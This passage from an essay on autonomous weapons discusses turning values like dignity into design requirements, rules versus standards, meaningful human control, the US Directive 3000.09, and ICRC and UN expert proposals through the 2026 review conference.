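In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, described a method for getting from one end of this range to the other. A *value hierarchy* has a value at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In one example, hen housing, the value is animal welfare, one norm is enough living space, and the requirement is a minimum floor area for each bird. Designers move down the hierarchy by *specifying* each item, which means saying more exactly what it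 covers, when it applies and what would satisfy it. They can also move up by asking what each item is *for the sake of*. The floor area is for the sake of living space, which is for the sake of welfare.

The downward steps are choices, not deductions. "Welfare" does not entail any particular number of square centimetres, and people with different values will choose different numbers. Van de Poel claims that the hierarchy makes these choices visible, so that others can dispute them.

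For an autonomous weapon, one path down from dignity might look like this:

| Level | Wording | What this step leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Respect the dignity of every person | |
| Norm | Do not attack anyone who is out of the fight | Whether a machine may kill people at all, and how it may treat those still fighting |
| Narrower norm | Do not attack anyone who is signalling surrender | People too badly hurt to signal |
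| Requirement | Hold fire if the recogniser gives at least a 20 per cent chance that both hands are raised | White flags, beacons, people with one usable arm, and anyone the recogniser scores too low |

The 20 per cent is an invented figure, and any other would need a defence too.

If the norm is instead that no machine may select a person as a target, the requirement might be that the weapon carries only a radar receiver, or that its target profile contains only objects. Compliance doesn't depend on recognising who has surrendered, so much less can go wrong in building the norm into the machine. But the requirement also forbids more, including the villagers' sentry gun. In general, excluding a whole class of targets preserves more of the value than a rule for sorting people within the class, but it also rules out some attacks that the value might allow.

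The upward direction, from a requirement to the reason for it, is more useful for the heuristics proposal. For example, a requirement might make an operator watch 20 seconds of video before approving each strike. Engineers who know only the requirement will be satisfied when the timer works. If they also know that the delay is meant to make the operator consider the person on the screen, they can see that a quota of 80 approvals an hour defeats that purpose. The machine holds only the requirements in the bottom row, so someone else has to remember the reasons above them and notice when the requirements no longer serve those reasons.

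### A constraint that can be outweighed

An obvious objection is that treating a constraint as a heuristic lets people set aside a rule that is supposed to hold. If a commander may ignore the rule against killing prisoners whenever it looks unhelpful, the prisoners have very little protection.

Hare would reply that people should weigh the rule during the calm reflection in which they select it, not in battle, and that soldiers should learn it so thoroughly that breaking it is almost unthinkable. This approach protects prisoners quite well in practice, but it is less convincing as an account of what a constraint is. An officer who believes that the rule is only useful, and who feels sure that this case is an exception, has no further reason to obey it. Armies can reduce this danger by having reviewers and lawyers do the critical thinking in peacetime and giving the commander no authority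 to reopen the question.

The duty view is in a better position, because the heuristic that yields is only an aid to following the duty. A soldier may abandon the presumption about doubtful cases once the doubt is gone, but the duty not to attack civilians still applies. However, the view also faces every problem about how to follow an absolute duty when the facts are only probable, including where to set the threshold.

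A prompt gives no verdict, so it can't constrain an attack by itself. But an army can make the procedure absolute by forbidding anyone to launch a weapon with people in its target profile until a named reviewer has examined it. People can be nearly certain of complying with that rule because they know whether the review took place, whereas they usually can't be with "never attack a civilian". The rule constrains only the process, though, so a careless review would satisfy it as well as a careful one.

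### Haste and deference to machines

Heuristics meant for people are useful only if people apply them, and in war people are rushed and a machine's judgment can seem better than their own. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado bomber that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide. They could have questioned the classification, but the British inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising general threats instead of spotting false alarms.

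MacIntosh similarly observes that officials who decide whether to admit refugees by scoring checklists are already "very slow cogs" in a machine that policy makers designed. MacIntosh means this as an argument for automation, but it can equally be a warning about the heuristics proposal, since a planner who answers the prompts by rote adds delay and no judgement.

Simple rules can nevertheless work well under pressure, sometimes better than open-ended judgement. In *On the Role of Psychological Heuristics in Operational Research* (2016), Niklas Keller and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos proposed a short series of yes-or-no questions for soldiers at checkpoints in Afghanistan. The first was whether an approaching car held more than one person, because suicide bombers usually drove alone. They applied the questions to records of about a thousand past incidents and estimated that using them would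 have cut civilian casualties by more than half. The estimate is based on past behaviour, and bombers who learned of the rule could take a passenger. Such a rule is also exact enough to program. A soldier using it could still make exceptions, such as for a lone driver who is obviously having a heart attack, but a machine's exceptions would have to come from its code or training.

In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Rebera and Wood (2025) consider whether soldiers who fight from a distance should rely more on rules. Some scholars think they should, because a pilot in no danger has little need of courage, and people who select targets "by committee" have little chance to show mercy. Such pilots also have time to deliberate, so clear rules might serve them better than the traditional virtues. Rebera and Wood reply that soldiers never merely apply a rule. They must interpret it and recognise its exceptions,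 which takes *practical wisdom*, the ability to see what matters morally in a situation and weigh it well. Soldiers acquire this by imitating good examples and by practice. Rebera and Wood also point out that the warrior virtues survived the crossbow, which a church council condemned in 1139, and later the rifle and the aeroplane.

As evidence, they cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine, which they think clearly shows that the virtues still matter. A case reported by the Wall Street Journal, for example, supports this view. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, Ukrainian pilots who had been attacking a Russian soldier saw him plead for his life with gestures. They stopped, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to their lines. A rule about arm positions would not have led them to drop the note.

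Other drone pilots in the same war have behaved very differently. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity. Those pilots could see their victims on a screen. Human judgement made both the capture near Bakhmut and the hunting of civilians possible, so its presence does not guarantee restraint. Ukrainian pilots are also an imperfect test of fighting without risk because, as Rebera and Wood note, many work close enough to the front to be in nearly constant danger.

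The argument is strongest for drones with pilots. Practical wisdom depends on the details of a situation, and the pilots near Bakhmut had those details in front of them. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon for six hours has only a forecast of them, and the designer has even less to go on. Their judgement still has some value, since they can decide that a valley full of farmers is the wrong place for the weapon. But the heuristics proposal supports keeping pilots more than it supports trusting commanders who launch weapons and leave them unsupervised.

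### Standards as excuses

Vague standards can also help armies excuse themselves. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his retreating troops destroy much of Finnmark in northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit, which did not come. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes in 1948 but acquitted him on this charge, since he could honestly have concluded that "urgent military necessity" required the destruction. The tribunal had some reason to judge him on what he knew, but under such a standard most of the evidence that the damage was justified comes from the person who did it.

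Exact rules also give commanders excuses. If a rule requires 95 per cent confidence and a weapon attacks at 96, its commander can say that the strike complied, even if waiting five minutes would have removed the doubt. Under a standard, a court could at least ask why nobody waited. Armies could make standards harder to abuse by requiring commanders to record, before launch, what they expected the weapon to encounter and why they thought the risk acceptable. A court would then have more evidence than the commander's later recollection, though this would help only in countries whose courts examine such decisions.

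### Human control in the US directive

Much of the diplomatic argument has been about one standard, *meaningful human control*. The British organisation Article 36 began circulating the phrase in 2013, and campaigners adopted it because it names what they fear losing without committing them to a definition. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots took the view that people can bear responsibility only for weapons under such control. It also treats users' working knowledge of a system as a key part of control.

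*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed definition of such control. Its *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Its *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to watch each strike. Testers could partly check tracking with the kind of simulation they might use to test for intention, and an army could name the person tracing requires. The remaining difficulty is that people still dispute which moral reasons are relevant.

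The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued on 25 January 2023, instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator, as Sari (2026) observes. But "appropriate" is a standard to be judged case by case, not a fixed rule. The US government told the Geneva experts in 2018 that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon, and that judgement over the use of force need not mean manual control. This flexibility makes sense for systems as different as radars and torpedoes, but it also makes it hard to say what would breach the requirement.

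The directive is more exact about when and where a weapon may attack. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Engineers can build a weapon that follows a boundary and time limit entered by the commander, and testers can check that it does. The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, so it works partly by prompting people to examine the weapons.

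### The Red Cross proposals and the Geneva text

The ICRC wants more of the law to consist of rules. Since 2021 it has recommended limits on the types of target autonomous weapons can attack, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which armies use them, such as only where there are no civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) put two of the limits on targets into treaty language. One clause would prohibit weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

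Both are good specifications, or nearly so. Reviewers can check whether a target profile includes people, and states can list military objects, although a retired tank in a playground would still look like a military object. The ICRC defends the restriction by arguing that a civilian bus that has carried troops may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes, while a warship is much less likely to change use in this way.

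The ICRC justifies the ban on targeting people on the grounds that it finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of illegal attacks, including on wounded and surrendering soldiers. This is a judgement about most cases, but the ban has no exceptions. Like a speed limit, which applies even to very good drivers, it would cover even an unusually accurate weapon.

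The governments' own text took the opposite approach. Since 2024, a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) had been drafting "elements" for a possible agreement under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. In December 2025, its *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures for achieving this, some of them quite concrete.

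| Clause | Text | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No target profile that represents people | ICRC proposal | Specification |
| Only objects that are military by nature | ICRC proposal | Specification, once states agree a list |
| Stop or ask the operator if an attack can't be completed in the set time and area | US directive | Specification, once the commander sets limits |
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | GGE on LAWS draft | A form with blanks for each mission |
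| The system may not "significantly" change its own mission parameters | GGE on LAWS draft | Specification except for one word |
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | GGE on LAWS draft | Standard |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | US directive | Standard |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | GGE on LAWS draft | Standard |
| "Due regard for ethical considerations" | GGE on LAWS draft | Standard |

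The chair, a Dutch ambassador, tried to make some of the wording testable. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material", which he thought less ambiguous. He also changed a duty to ensure that people understand a system to a duty to ensure that they *can* understand it, because understanding is difficult to ensure. The new duty is easier to check but serves its purpose less directly, as requirements do in a value hierarchy.

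The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version drops the reference to ethical considerations. It also drops some of the terms closest to engineering: predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as references to design and development. "Due regard for ethical considerations" would have been very hard to enforce, but it was the only phrase in the list of control measures under which commanders would have had to consider more than the law. Without it, the measures cover a constraint such as dignity only where the law already reflects it.

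The report's definition depends on what a combination of weapons and other components is "capable of" doing, not on intention. In a UN transcript, the chair explained that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on the purpose of the design. Capability is easier to test than purpose, but the clause is not quite precise enough to be a specification. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that an earlier draft required the parts to be functionally integrated, while the final one requires only that they operate together. If different sensors in a network may find the target on different days, reviewers may be unable to say in advance which parts belong to the weapon they must review.

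Governments also disagree about what they accepted on human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair had moved the phrase from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about obligations specific to these weapons. Yet the UN transcript records Turkey saying in September that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct control. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but said that states should decide its forms and methods. Austria warned at the same meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. These statements are fairly strong evidence for the worry about excuses, because each government has explained in advance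 why its practice will comply.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate was weakened on the last night of the November review conference, which decided what to do with the text. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 and that every decision will need consensus.

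That mandate doesn't exclude the ICRC's clauses, but it favours standards. A government can agree to a standard like "human judgement" without changing what it does, but it can't do the same with a ban on target profiles that represent people, because an inspector could check the file for them.
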